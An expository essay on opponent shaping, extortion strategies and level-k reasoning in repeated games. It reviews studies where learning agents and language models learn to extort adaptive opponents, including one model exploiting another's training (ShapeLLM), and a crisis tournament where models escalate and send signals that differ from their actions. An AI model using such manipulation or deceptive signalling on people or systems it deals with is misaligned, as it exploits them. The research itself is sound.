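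A deterrent threat usually works on an opponent's beliefs rather than its parameters. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) shows that the same mathematics covers both. An agent's slope always divides into a direct effect and an effect through whatever the opponent updates, whether network weights or a belief about whom it is facing. Suppose a resolute A would mobilize 90% of the time and a bluffing A 30%. If B starts undecided and sees A mobilize, its belief that A is resolute rises from 50% to 75%, and the shaping term credits A for that rise. If B expects bluffers to mobilize just as often as resolute opponents, its belief stays at 50% and A gets no such credit.

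How two shapers affect each other depends on the game. Suppose both sides adjust their probability of aggression directly, starting at 50%, with a look-ahead rate of 0.1. Positive numbers in the table represent a push toward aggression.

| | Standoff game | Surprise-attack game |
|---|---|---|
| Naive slope | −4 | +2 |
| Anticipation | +4 | +1.2 |
| Shaping | +6 | −4.2 |
| Total | +6 | −1 |

In the standoff game, each side predicts that the other's chance of pressing will drop from 50% to 10%, which cancels its own reason to back off. The shaping term then favors pressing harder to make the other retreat further. If both take steps of the size they attribute to each other, both press with certainty after one step. They keep pressing, losing 10 in every encounter, because each still expects the other to give way next. A side that uses the same rule against a naive opponent wins the strait.

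In the surprise-attack game, shaping has the opposite effect. A side that becomes less likely to strike gives its opponent a reason to do the same, so the shaping term rewards restraint. Starting from the same 50-50 chance of striking, two naive learners end in war and two LOLA learners end in peace. One of each still ends in war, because the naive side's chance of striking rises faster than the LOLA side can bring it down. These outcomes depend on the look-ahead rate and, as Zhao and colleagues would point out, on the choice to adjust probabilities directly. In the standoff game, a look-ahead rate below 0.045 would let both sides back away from a collision.

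A conditional threat can therefore discipline an opponent that adapts, but it can lead to disaster when both sides make one and each expects the other to yield. The colliding systems have evidence of their mistake, because each predicted that the other's chance of pressing would fall by 40 percentage points and it rose by 50 instead. A system that compared the two numbers could conclude that its opponent was not a naive learner and stop relying on the shaping term, but LOLA's update rule doesn't make this comparison.

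## Shaping over long interactions: from extortion to cooperation

LOLA uses a formula for its opponent's next learning step. Another approach trains an agent on its total payoff over a long interaction with a learning opponent. The agent treats the opponent's whole course of learning as part of its environment. It learns by trial and error which of its actions lead the opponent to learn something useful to the agent.

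*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, a method of this kind that plays on two levels. The inner game is an ordinary repeated game such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the outer game, each move is the choice of a policy for one episode of the inner game. The opponent updates its policy after each episode, and M-FOS then chooses again. M-FOS is scored on its total over 100 episodes, so a policy that loses points at first can still be worthwhile if it makes the opponent easier to exploit later. M-FOS doesn't need to know the opponent's payoffs or learning rule, although in small games it could see the opponent's current policy.

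Lu and colleagues used the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the original LOLA experiments. Their version of Chicken matches the standoff game, except that each side loses 100 instead of 10 in a collision. The table gives average payoffs.

| Pairing | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS against naive learner | −0.51 and −2.14 | 0.97 and −1.03 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 and −2.09 | −0.94 and 0.87 |
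| LOLA against LOLA | −1.09 each | −85.96 each |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 each | −0.01 each |

Against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS plays tit-for-tat until the opponent cooperates reliably, then alternates between partial and outright exploitation. The naive learner's updates are too small to catch up, so it ends with less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting.

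In Chicken, the outcome depends on who commits first. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, while M-FOS starts from a random policy and ends up giving way. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS choose its first policy as well, it earned 0.5 and LOLA earned −1.5. Only a collision makes the joint payoff negative, so these scores imply a collision about once in 200 rounds. Two M-FOS agents collided about once in 10,000. Because training M-FOS agents against each other from the start tends to be unstable, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners and gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents, an idea from the cognitive hierarchy.

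Later methods are simpler. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes Shaper, a simplified form of M-FOS in which a single network plays the game and keeps a memory of earlier episodes. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) remove the outer game. They assume that an opponent favors the actions it expects to bring the highest return, and their agent influences those returns.

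### Extortion in numbers

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an opponent that could see its next policy and play the best response to it. M-FOS still scored higher than the opponent, using a policy close to *extortion*, which William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that in an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who reacts only to the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. An extorter uses this relationship to get the larger share of whatever both players gain over mutual defection.

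Suppose mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection pays 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Cooperating then always costs a player 1 and gives the other 2. Player A cooperates with probability 5/7 if B cooperated in the previous round, and defects if B defected. If B cooperates in a share q of all rounds, A cooperates in 5q/7 of them, and their average payoffs are

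B: −q + 2 × 5q/7 = 3q/7

A: −5q/7 + 2q = 9q/7

A earns three times as much as B, whatever B does. But B's payoff rises with q, so a learner that follows its own payoff will eventually cooperate all the time, earning 0.43 per round to A's 1.29.

More generally, A can return cooperation with any probability r. B gains from cooperating as long as r is above one-half. At r = 1, A is playing tit-for-tat and the two share the gains equally. When r is just above one-half, A earns almost 1.5 per round and B almost nothing. B could refuse to cooperate until A offered better terms, but both would earn 0 in the meantime. Lu and colleagues note that refusing would require B to understand that A's policy can change, which a naive learner doesn't.

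### Why two extorters might cooperate

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses extortion to explain, in three steps, how selfish agents come to cooperate. The paper calls an agent *learning-aware* if it observes many successive games and so sees how its opponent changes between them.

First, learning-aware agents extort naive learners. In the experiments, they did so even when they began by always defecting, and the policies they found were close to Press and Dyson's formula.

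In the second step, two extorters meet. Suppose each returns cooperation with probability 5/7 and both cooperate in the first round. Cooperation soon dies out, and each gets an expected total of only 3.5, however long the game lasts. If A alone raises its probability to 1, its total rises to 5 and B's rises to 8. B has the same reason to become more generous. In this example, an extorter gains by becoming more generous whenever the other side returns cooperation more than half the time. Any successful extorter must do that to give its victims a reason to cooperate, so the same incentive works on another extorter.

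When Meulemans and colleagues let two trained extorters learn against each other, both became cooperative. An extorter that could tell other extorters from victims might avoid conceding to the wrong opponents. But *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that an advantage from recognizing opponents is short-lived, because opposing strategies evolve to defeat the recognition.

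The third step explains how the process starts. If both agents always defect, neither gains by occasionally returning cooperation, because the other never cooperates. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. When naive learners were added, a defector could gain by occasionally returning cooperation, because a naive learner cooperates more once its cooperation is rewarded. In a mixed group, agents that started out almost always defecting first learned to extort the naive learners and later learned to cooperate with each other.

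This account also helps explain why two LOLA agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma with few look-ahead steps but do badly with 20. Meulemans and colleagues found that with 20 steps, both agents were trying to extort each other rather than reverting to unconditional defection. Each was planning against a simulated learner that had moved far from its real opponent. Adding the naive slope, which treats the opponent as it currently is, improved the agents' results.

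The same researchers tested a game closer to a physical conflict. Two players collect apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a nearby river clean, and either player can freeze the other for five time steps. Learning-aware agents led naive learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less. In groups with both kinds of agent, the learning-aware ones attacked each other less as training went on and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods.

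Cooperation depended on the details of the training rule. Any single game barely influences a naive learner that updates on a batch of 16, so a shaper has to add up many small effects. M-FOS's rule gives too much weight to the current game here. When Meulemans and colleagues applied it to networks that take long histories as input, the whole group ended up defecting.

### Mixed-pool training

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (February 2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that the process doesn't need separate naive and learning-aware agents. They trained small *sequence models*, networks that take the history of a game and produce the next move, much as a language model produces the next word. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed opponents. The fixed opponents had the same kind of five-number policy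 as the first LOLA agents, with each probability of cooperating drawn at random. Games lasted 100 rounds and used the payoffs from the extortion example. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the agent predicted the next 15 rounds after each possible move and favored moves with better predicted payoffs. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other when results were averaged over 10 runs from different random starting points.

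Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when the experimenters removed the fixed opponents. It also collapsed when they identified each opponent at the start of the game, by giving the agent a fixed opponent's probabilities or a label for a fellow learner.

Weis and colleagues explain this by the need of an agent facing unknown opponents to work out during the game whom it is playing, and adapt. This is *in-context learning*: the agent's behavior changes with the history while its network's parameters stay the same. Because the agent learns quickly within a game, others can extort it, while slower changes to its parameters between games teach it to extort others. An agent that knows its opponent in advance doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its opponent has no learning to shape.

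They tested this chain one link at a time:

1. Agents trained only against fixed opponents learned to find the best response to each within a single game.
2. The experimenters froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, earning about 0.9 per round with the prediction method and 1.25 with standard reinforcement learning.
3. Two extorters trained against each other became more cooperative, both during games and from one game to the next.

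The last link was weaker for standard reinforcement learning, where some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

The second link matters for any system that adapts to what it has just seen. The victim was exploited even though its parameters never changed, so a military could not rule out this kind of exploitation just by no longer retraining its system after deployment.

The cooperation may also depend on the agents' limitations. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out that if both players know when a prisoner's dilemma will end, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Defecting is best in the last round whatever happened before, so the players have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues chose 100 rounds because that is close enough to an endless game for networks this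 small. A more capable system might count the rounds, follow this reasoning and defect from the start.

### One language model steering another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapts the same approach to language models with a method called ShapeLLM. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and answered with a single token, such as "C" or "D", without first reasoning in writing. The naive learner updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes and saw a running count of each outcome, which gave it indirect evidence of the other model's learning.

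In the experiment's version of Chicken, both players get 2 if they swerve and −5 if they both go straight. If only one goes straight, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Like the surprise-attack game, the stag hunt has a good equilibrium and a bad one. Both players get 4 if they hunt stag together and 1 if they both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
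|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper rewarded for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average payoffs per round after training, and in the first three games the shaper got nearly the highest payoff the rules allow. In Chicken, pairs of naive learners had always ended up with one player swerving and the other going straight, but either player could win. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced its chance of swerving, and its opponent learned to swerve. This worked whether the opponent initially swerved about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the stag hunt, the shaper's influence helped both players, since 90% of the naive pairs had settled on hunting hare.

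In a control experiment, giving a naive learner a count of the outcomes so far in the current episode didn't produce shaping by itself. The learner seemed to benefit in Chicken, scoring 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38. But the result reversed to 1.00 and 3.00 when the opponent used different words for the two actions, which changed the opponent's initial play.

It is still unclear how broadly the method works. The experimenters adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game, and they didn't test larger models or let the players talk. They also never paired two shapers, so the results don't show whether two language models trained this way would collide in Chicken, as LOLA agents do.

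### When one failure ends the game

All these agents meet again after every defection or collision and learn from it. In the prediction version of Weis and colleagues' experiment, each run collected about 60 million rounds of play. Nuclear rivals, by contrast, have had only a handful of serious crises and might not survive a failure.

The difference changes what an opponent can learn from a threat. Suppose A tries to train B to hold in the standoff game by pressing in every encounter. B presses half the time at first, and each encounter reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. On average, the two sides collide five times before B has learned to hold. If both survive every collision, A recovers its losses after about 55 encounters and profits from then on. If the first collision starts a war that ends the series, A has a 0.3% chance of finishing the training.

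A developer can simulate the disasters instead, but only its own system and the simulated opponents learn from the simulation. The real rival still has to learn from real encounters.

The punishments also differ. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player punishes by defecting, which is already its best response in any single round. In the standoff game, the only way to punish an opponent that keeps pressing is to collide with it. The three-step account comes from games where retaliating does the punisher little harm, and Weis and colleagues tested only the prisoner's dilemma.

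Repetition can stabilize the standoff game if the encounters are survivable and likely to continue. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* uses the phrase "shadow of the future" for the way later rounds can make conditional cooperation rational. Suppose both systems hold, and each expects that if it presses first, it will have to hold in all later encounters while the other presses. Pressing first then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later encounter, so neither side gains by pressing first if the chance of another encounter is always at least one-half. The threat of this punishment is credible because pressing is the best response to an opponent that holds, and carrying it out doesn't require a collision. The threat won't deter a side that believes the present crisis will settle the matter for good.

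### What could carry over to small confrontations

Repeated games are a better model for drone interceptions, signal jamming or ships that shadow each other, because the losses are usually small and both sides are still there the next day. For these encounters, the best-supported result is that one side can exploit an opponent that adapts, as M-FOS, learning-aware agents, sequence models and language models all did. A system that retrained after each incident could gradually learn to give way, even though every update looked like an improvement.

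Operators could check whether their system earns less than a simple fixed policy would guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, ShapeLLM's victim would have failed this check, since it earned 0.10 when always defecting guaranteed at least 1. But the check would have missed the exploitation in Chicken, the game that most resembles a standoff, because the victim earned 1.01 and always swerving guarantees 1. In that game, operators would have to look for a trend in how often their system gives way.

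There is less reason to expect rivals to push each other into cooperation. The agents that did so had trained together, or at least against each other, for a very long time. Rivals also know whom they are facing, and a developer who built that knowledge into training would come close to the condition in which Weis and colleagues saw cooperation collapse. Training against a wide range of unidentified opponents might help, but nobody in these studies tried it on a standoff with damaging collisions.

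A single mistake can end even established cooperation. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on. With the payoffs from the extortion example, their average falls from 1 to 0.5. A faulty jammer could start the same exchange between two drone systems, unless at least one of them sometimes did not retaliate.

Habits learned in small encounters could also be dangerous in a large one. If B has given way a hundred times over fishing boats, A's opponent model may predict that B will give way over the strait itself. But B's payoffs would be different there, and A would have no record of how B behaves when the stakes are that high.

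## How deeply language models reason about opponents

In earlier sections, designers chose how deeply their agents reasoned about opponents, or at least what learning rule the agents followed. A language model's reasoning depth instead emerges from training, and researchers have to estimate it from how the model plays games.

### Inferring depth from choices

The simplest way to estimate a player's level is to compare its choice with what each level would choose. This works only if the levels choose differently, and in many games they don't. In the standoff game, when level-0 chooses by coin toss, levels 1, 3 and 5 all hold, so a decision to hold can't distinguish them. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) find the same flaw in a negotiation game that an earlier study used to measure language models. Two players each claim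 part of a pool of items, and both get nothing if their claims overlap. The best response to any claim is to ask for everything else, so level-1 claims whatever level-0 leaves, and level-2 makes the same claim as level-0.

Zhang and Sarkar designed games in which each level of reasoning they wanted to measure leads to a different action. In one, five players sit in a circle, and each asks for an amount from 1 to 20 and receives it. A player earns a bonus of 10 for asking for exactly 3 less than the neighbor on one side, and a bonus of 3 for asking for exactly 7 more than the neighbor on the other. If a level-0 player asks for 20, players at levels 1 through 9 ask for 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that just subtracts 3 at every step can be detected because it misses the jumps up to 18 and 19.

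In a repeated game, researchers can fit several mathematical models of a player to all its choices and see which predicts them best. A reinforcement learner repeats actions that have led to high rewards and ignores the opponent. A first-order player tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action. A second-order player also considers how its own choices change what the opponent expects. The best of these models may still describe the player poorly, so a careful study also simulates it and checks that it behaves like the real player.

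A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its depth than its choices are, though it seems more direct. Zhang and Sarkar cite experiments in which language models acted on features of the prompt that their explanations never mentioned, or justified answers they had already settled on. A model may also have been trained on many accounts of level-k reasoning, so it could write out a level-k argument without using it to make its choice.

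### Tests against programmed opponents

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model agents. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models.

In the *inspection game*, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee wants to work only when the employer inspects, and the employer wants to inspect only when the employee shirks, so their best responses form a loop. Every participant played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that reasoned at second order. People averaged about 27 points per round.

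| Model | Points per round, ordinary prompt | Points per round, asked to predict the employer first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

Asking the models to predict the employer helped all three, although only GPT-4.1 predicted better than chance. DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's were significantly worse. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked in at least 95% of rounds, so part of the gain may have come from varying their choices. After the change of prompt, the second-order description fitted Gemini's choices best, despite Gemini's poor predictions.

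The study also shows why the best-fitting description of a model's behavior should be checked by simulation. With the ordinary prompt, reinforcement learning gave the best fit for DeepSeek and GPT-4.1. But the simulated learners worked in 66% and 59% of rounds, respectively, compared with 1% and 5% for the real models.

The other game was rock-paper-scissors, played for 40 rounds against programs at level 0, 1 or 2. The researchers replaced the names of the moves with letters, because language models tend to favor some of the usual names. GPT-5 scored highest against all three opponents. Its total rose by about 2.3 points with each extra opponent level, while people's totals fell by about 1.3 and DeepSeek's by about 9.3. The researchers estimated that GPT-5 mostly played one level above each opponent, while people did so reliably only against level 0.

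The comparison favored GPT-5 in some ways. It could see the last ten rounds and take as long as it needed, while people had three seconds per choice and no record of past rounds. People also played the three opponents in turn. The researchers combined three separate runs of GPT-5 into one artificial participant, and each run played only one opponent, so GPT-5 never had to notice that its opponent had changed.

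The evidence for how GPT-5 won is weaker than the evidence that it won. Sohail and colleagues tracked its reasoning level with a flexible description of play, but a simpler description fitted its choices better after a penalty for complexity. Playing at the right level had no statistically reliable link with a higher score in any group. The opponents were fixed programs of depth 2 at most. The researchers collected the models' choices between August and October 2025.

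### Retrieved and computed levels

A model can *compute* its level by working out best responses from the payoffs, or *retrieve* it by recognizing the type of game and giving the answer that its training has linked to that type. In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) argues that the Qwen 2.5 models, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, retrieve their level.

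In a single round of the two-thirds guessing game, among models of up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones generally chose lower numbers. Each model kept giving one or two numbers, while people's guesses were spread out. The 3-billion-parameter model was an exception. It guessed about 0.9, close to the equilibrium, when Teo compressed its weights to four bits, but 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen, so the low guess was a side effect of rounding the weights rather than a result of very deep reasoning.

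The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, also broke the trend by always guessing 44.4, not far below the level-0 average of 50. This number equals 100 × (2/3)². A player would reach it by ruling out every number above 66.7, which can never be the best guess, and then every number above two-thirds of that. The model may therefore have taken two steps of reasoning, starting from 100 instead of 50.

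Teo's evidence that the level stays fixed over time comes from another game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token a player puts in a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the average contributions of models of every size rose slightly. The largest model gave between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more if the game had no fixed end, which is consistent with theory. But it generally kept giving in a round that the prompt identified as the last. Teo concludes that it recognized the type of game without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the end.

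A model's continued giving is weak evidence about how deeply it reasons. Keeping every token is the best response whatever the others do, so a model that keeps giving may be cooperative rather than unable to learn. The failure to stop cooperating in the last round may also be limited to smaller models. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, including stronger ones, stopped cooperating in the final round.

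Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested retrieval more directly in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* by removing the names of the games. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved textbook games perfectly. They then gave it unnamed zero-sum games with random payoffs and asked for both players' equilibrium strategies. The model passed a game if at least one of its four attempts came close to equilibrium.

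| | 2 actions each | 3 actions each | 5 actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 18% | 2% |
| Picking the action with the least bad worst case | 72% | 74% | 28% |
| Model after training on solved games | 100% | 97% | 61% |

Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered the original model's score in the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Training worked much better, even for games with five actions per player, although the training games had only two or three. The trained model also solved about 95% of three-action games that the researchers had expanded to twelve actions by adding options no sensible player would use, but it failed almost all random twelve-action games. It had apparently learned to discard bad options, which is a form of step-by-step reasoning about both players. But the task involved no opponent, so it measured the model's ability to compute an equilibrium,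 not to predict another player's choices.

Retrieving a familiar answer could be dangerous in a crisis. Zhang and Sarkar cite an experiment by Georgousis and colleagues in which models kept playing the standard strategy of a familiar game after the payoffs changed and made it wrong. Likewise, a model might give the textbook answer to Chicken if a crisis sounded like Chicken but had the payoffs of the surprise-attack game.

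### When the model has to infer the opponent's depth

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on four games. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, from level 0 to level 9. In the other, the model saw only 30 of the opponent's past moves, which included some random noise. The table gives the range across the four models when the noise was lowest.

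| Game | Correct when given the level | Correct when given past moves |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 game | 49–91% | 81–91% |
| Circle of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |
| Auction in which losers also pay | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 1–3% |

When told what level to reason at, the models reasoned much deeper than the two or three steps typical of people. Sonnet scored lowest because it tended to stop one level short when the required depth exceeded 4, although its individual best responses were almost always right. These scores measure how deeply a model can reason, not what level it would expect of a real rival. Liu and Ziegler's theory also distinguishes between the two.

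Zhang and Sarkar attribute the lower scores in the other condition to difficulty in inferring the opponent's level, but their scoring explains at least some of the drop. In the demand game, two players each ask for an amount from 1 to 20. If the requests add up to 20 or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, the player who asked for less gets 80% of their request and the other gets nothing. A level-1 opponent should ask for 19, so the scoring counts only 18 as correct.

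With the noise that Zhang and Sarkar added, however, this opponent asks for 19 only about 41% of the time and usually asks for less. Asking for 18 then earns about 5.9 on average, while asking for 15 earns about 10.5. The scoring would still count 15 as wrong, even though it earns more.

The same problem affects the hardest trials of the modified 11–20 game. Players ask for 50 to 70 and get 24 extra for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. Against a level-9 opponent, who should ask for 52, the answer scored as correct is 50. In 64 of 80 trials, the models instead made the level-0 request of 70. But the noisy opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 yields about 68 on average, while asking for 70 always yields at least 70.

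Against level-0 opponents, the models correctly stated what the opponent would do but then acted several levels too deep. This looks like overthinking, unless they were again allowing for noise. The models were right more often when their written reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about the models' choice. Sonnet was right 40% of the time with such a remark and 19% without. These figures combine all four games, so the remarks may just have been more common in the games with higher scores.

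### Size, training or the game

Size alone probably doesn't explain why GPT-5 adapted to its opponents while the Qwen 2.5 models seemed not to. Qwen 3.6 27B is smaller than the largest model Teo tested, yet it chose correctly in more than 80% of trials in every game when the prompt gave the opponent's level. The model that Nie and colleagues trained went from 2% to 61% with almost no added parameters. Zhang and Sarkar cite a study by Kader and Lee that repeated Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games and found that models trained to reason before answering took about three steps, compared with fewer than two for people.

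Training therefore looks more important than size, although none of these studies varied reasoning training alone. Sohail and colleagues suggest that size contributed to GPT-5's lead, but GPT-5 also reasoned at length before each choice, unlike the other models.

The results also depend on the game. GPT-5 outscored people in rock-paper-scissors but only matched them in the inspection game, where the program added randomness to its choices, which limited what anyone could gain by predicting it. In Teo's game with the shared pot, a player who only wanted to maximize its own tokens had no reason to predict the others.

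### Guessing too low against people

A model that reasons further than people do can lose to them. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five language models 16 versions of the guessing game that people had played in earlier experiments. The models generally guessed closer to the equilibrium than people had. Teo puts the models' average guess at about 18, compared with 37 for people. In Nagel's experiment, the best choice was about 24.5, so a guess of 18 would have lost to any guess between 18 and 31. The equilibrium guess of 0 would have lost to any other guess below 49.

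Alekseenko and colleagues found that the models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But in the simplest case, with only two players, all five models missed that a guess of 0 can't lose, because two-thirds of the average is always closer to the lower number. People often miss this too. In an earlier experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of professionals at decision-making conferences chose 0.

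*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on records of people playing the guessing game over several rounds. Each model received the averages from earlier rounds and chose the next number.

| Model | Sessions won |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |

GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning, won about twice as often as the newer GPT-5.4, which reasons at length. Overthinking could produce this result, but a win rate doesn't show whether the losing guesses were too low or too high. Win rates also depend on the size of the group, since ten equally good players would each win 10% of the time, so the figures are more useful for comparing models with each other than with people.

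*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people did better than language models. In its game, each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever made more trips to a state won it. Every entry played every other. More than 200 people took part, and they took all of the top ten places even when the organizers added an equal number of entries from language models. Many of the best entries put exactly 21 trips into several states, just enough to beat a rival who puts 20 into each of five. Entrants who reasoned less or more deeply than the most successful ones had no clear advantage over those with the most basic strategies.

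The best depth of reasoning to use against people may also change once they know they are playing a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment that included the guessing game. If people expect a language model to be rational, they may guess lower against it than against each other, and the older human averages would then be a poor guide for the model. In the campaign game, however, people barely changed their strategies when language models joined.

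### Language models against each other

There is very little evidence on the case that matters most for two automated rivals, where both players are language models that can adapt. In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) paired six older models for 30 rounds in each of 15 games, including two related to Chicken. They fitted a level-k model and a cognitive hierarchy model to the choices. In the level-k fit, the models' average levels ranged from 0.7 to 1.1 when they couldn't see earlier rounds, and from 1.0 to 1.5 when they could. Discussing the game beforehand with another copy of the same model, which acted as an adviser, lowered the level of five of the six.

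Liu and colleagues found that a model's behavior changed little from one opponent to another, and they take this as evidence that their measure is reliable. It could also mean that the models weren't adapting to their opponents. The fitting method assumes that a player's mixture of levels stays the same for all 30 rounds, so it can't detect adaptation within a match. The researchers also found that allowing for levels above 3 hardly improved the fit. But in games this small, players at higher levels often make the same choices as players at lower ones, so deeper reasoning might not show up in the data even if it occurred.

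*Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) describes repeated guessing games among several kinds of language-model agents. The agents' estimated levels were between 0 and 1, lower than people's, the opposite of what Alekseenko and colleagues found. Their guesses still moved toward the equilibrium over the rounds, but as with Nagel's subjects, that doesn't necessarily mean they were reasoning more deeply.

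Neither study used a model as strong as GPT-5 or measured how each side's depth changed as the other adapted. GPT-5's success against fixed programs may not carry over to opponents that also adapt, because they can change their level as soon as GPT-5 identifies it. Suppose two copies of the same model play the standoff game repeatedly, and each always plays one level above the other's last move. If both start at level 1, both hold. Both then move to level 2 and press, then to level 3 and hold, and so on, so they collide in every second encounter. Each correctly identifies the level the other just used but doesn't predict that the other will change it.

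## Language models on both sides of simulated crises

A government's reputation helps protect it in a crisis, and how boldly it acts depends on what it thinks that reputation is. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021) estimates how much such higher-order beliefs influence people. When A stands firm, B raises its estimate of A's resolve, which is the direct effect. If A then expects B to be more cautious, A can be firmer still, and B has even more reason to give way. In a survey experiment on people they call quasi-elites, Dafoe and colleagues attributed 40% to 70% of a reputation's effect to beliefs about beliefs. On that estimate, the full effect is 1.7 to 3.3 times the direct one, much as mutual adjustment magnified a disturbance in Schelling's warning-system model.

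Before the Berlin crisis, Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated Soviet missile strength. American talk of a "missile gap" convinced him that the bluff had worked, so he escalated over Berlin. American officials did not believe him, and they let him find out by leaking intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. Khrushchev backed down because he no longer thought the Americans believed him.

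### A tournament of nuclear crises

Language models have played national leaders for several years. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and that a few arms races ended in nuclear use.

A later tournament at King's College London also recorded what each model expected of its opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. One side had the better nuclear arsenal and the other had the larger army.

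Every turn, each model assessed both sides, forecast the opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions described in words. Payne scored these actions from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. All-out conventional war scored 100, nuclear signaling 125, the first use of a nuclear weapon 450, and a threat to destroy cities 850.

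The side that took the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the difference in scores, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Threats against cities counted for less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, stated in the scenario, when the side with more territory would win.

The table leaves games between copies out of the wins. A positive bias means that opponents acted more forcefully than the model had forecast.

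| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average forecast error | Bias | Forecasts 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 85 | −6 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 97 | +43 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 149 | −55 | 8% |

The uneven scale makes these errors hard to interpret. Eleven conventional actions fall between 3 and 100, while a single step near the top can cover 150 points. An error of 85 can therefore be less than one step in a nuclear exchange, but it covers almost the whole range of conventional war. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it falls within 50 points. A forecast of large military exercises (40) would count as exact even if the opponent launched strikes deep inside the model's territory (90). By that standard, Claude's forecasts were exact 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%.

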